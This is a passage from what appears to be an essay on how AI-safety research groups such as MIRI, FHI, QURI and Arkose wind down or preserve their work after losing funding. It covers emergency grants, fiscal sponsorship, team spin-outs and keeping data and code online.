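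The application form was a good model for helping people in trouble because, according to one applicant, applicants were told to attach what they had already sent to FTX's fund and not to write anything new. If the grants to Soviet scientists are a guide, the money most helped applicants with few other options.

Open Philanthropy did not plan to guarantee that it would cover grants FTX's creditors might reclaim. A guarantee would have spared many people a long period of worry. But a commenter pointed out that creditors, who might not bother to sue a philosophy student with no savings, would have more reason to sue if a wealthy foundation had promised to pay.

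Fiscal sponsorship solves a narrower problem by sparing researchers the work of setting up a charity. A reader of MIRI's newsletter, dismayed that MIRI would not sponsor its former team, asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others were "going to eat". Sponsorship alone would not have paid the team, but it could have saved them months while they were looking for money. Ashgro later became AFFINE's fiscal sponsor.

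Only an early spin-out protects a whole team, but it is also the hardest option to arrange. FHI's governance team still had a head, a clear subject and a large staff when it moved. MIRI's mathematicians had no agreed leader or agenda when they left.

Data and code are much cheaper to save than a team. QURI's money will cover servers, software updates, legal costs and bookkeeping, and its founder expects those costs to fall. Some materials go out of date quickly, however. Arkose expected its reading list, list of jobs and funding, and database of researchers to stay online with fewer updates. Unlike a good paper, a list of professors looking for doctoral students is of little use after two years.

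Someone also has to want to use the materials. The Center for AI Policy's former researcher compiled internal documents for any group that tries again, and several people were excited by the idea of a successor. A volunteer offered to take over all of QURI and thought it would need about $1 million over two years. QURI's founder was willing to talk but doubted there was much to hand over beyond the software, because QURI had no staff and was known only to a small community.
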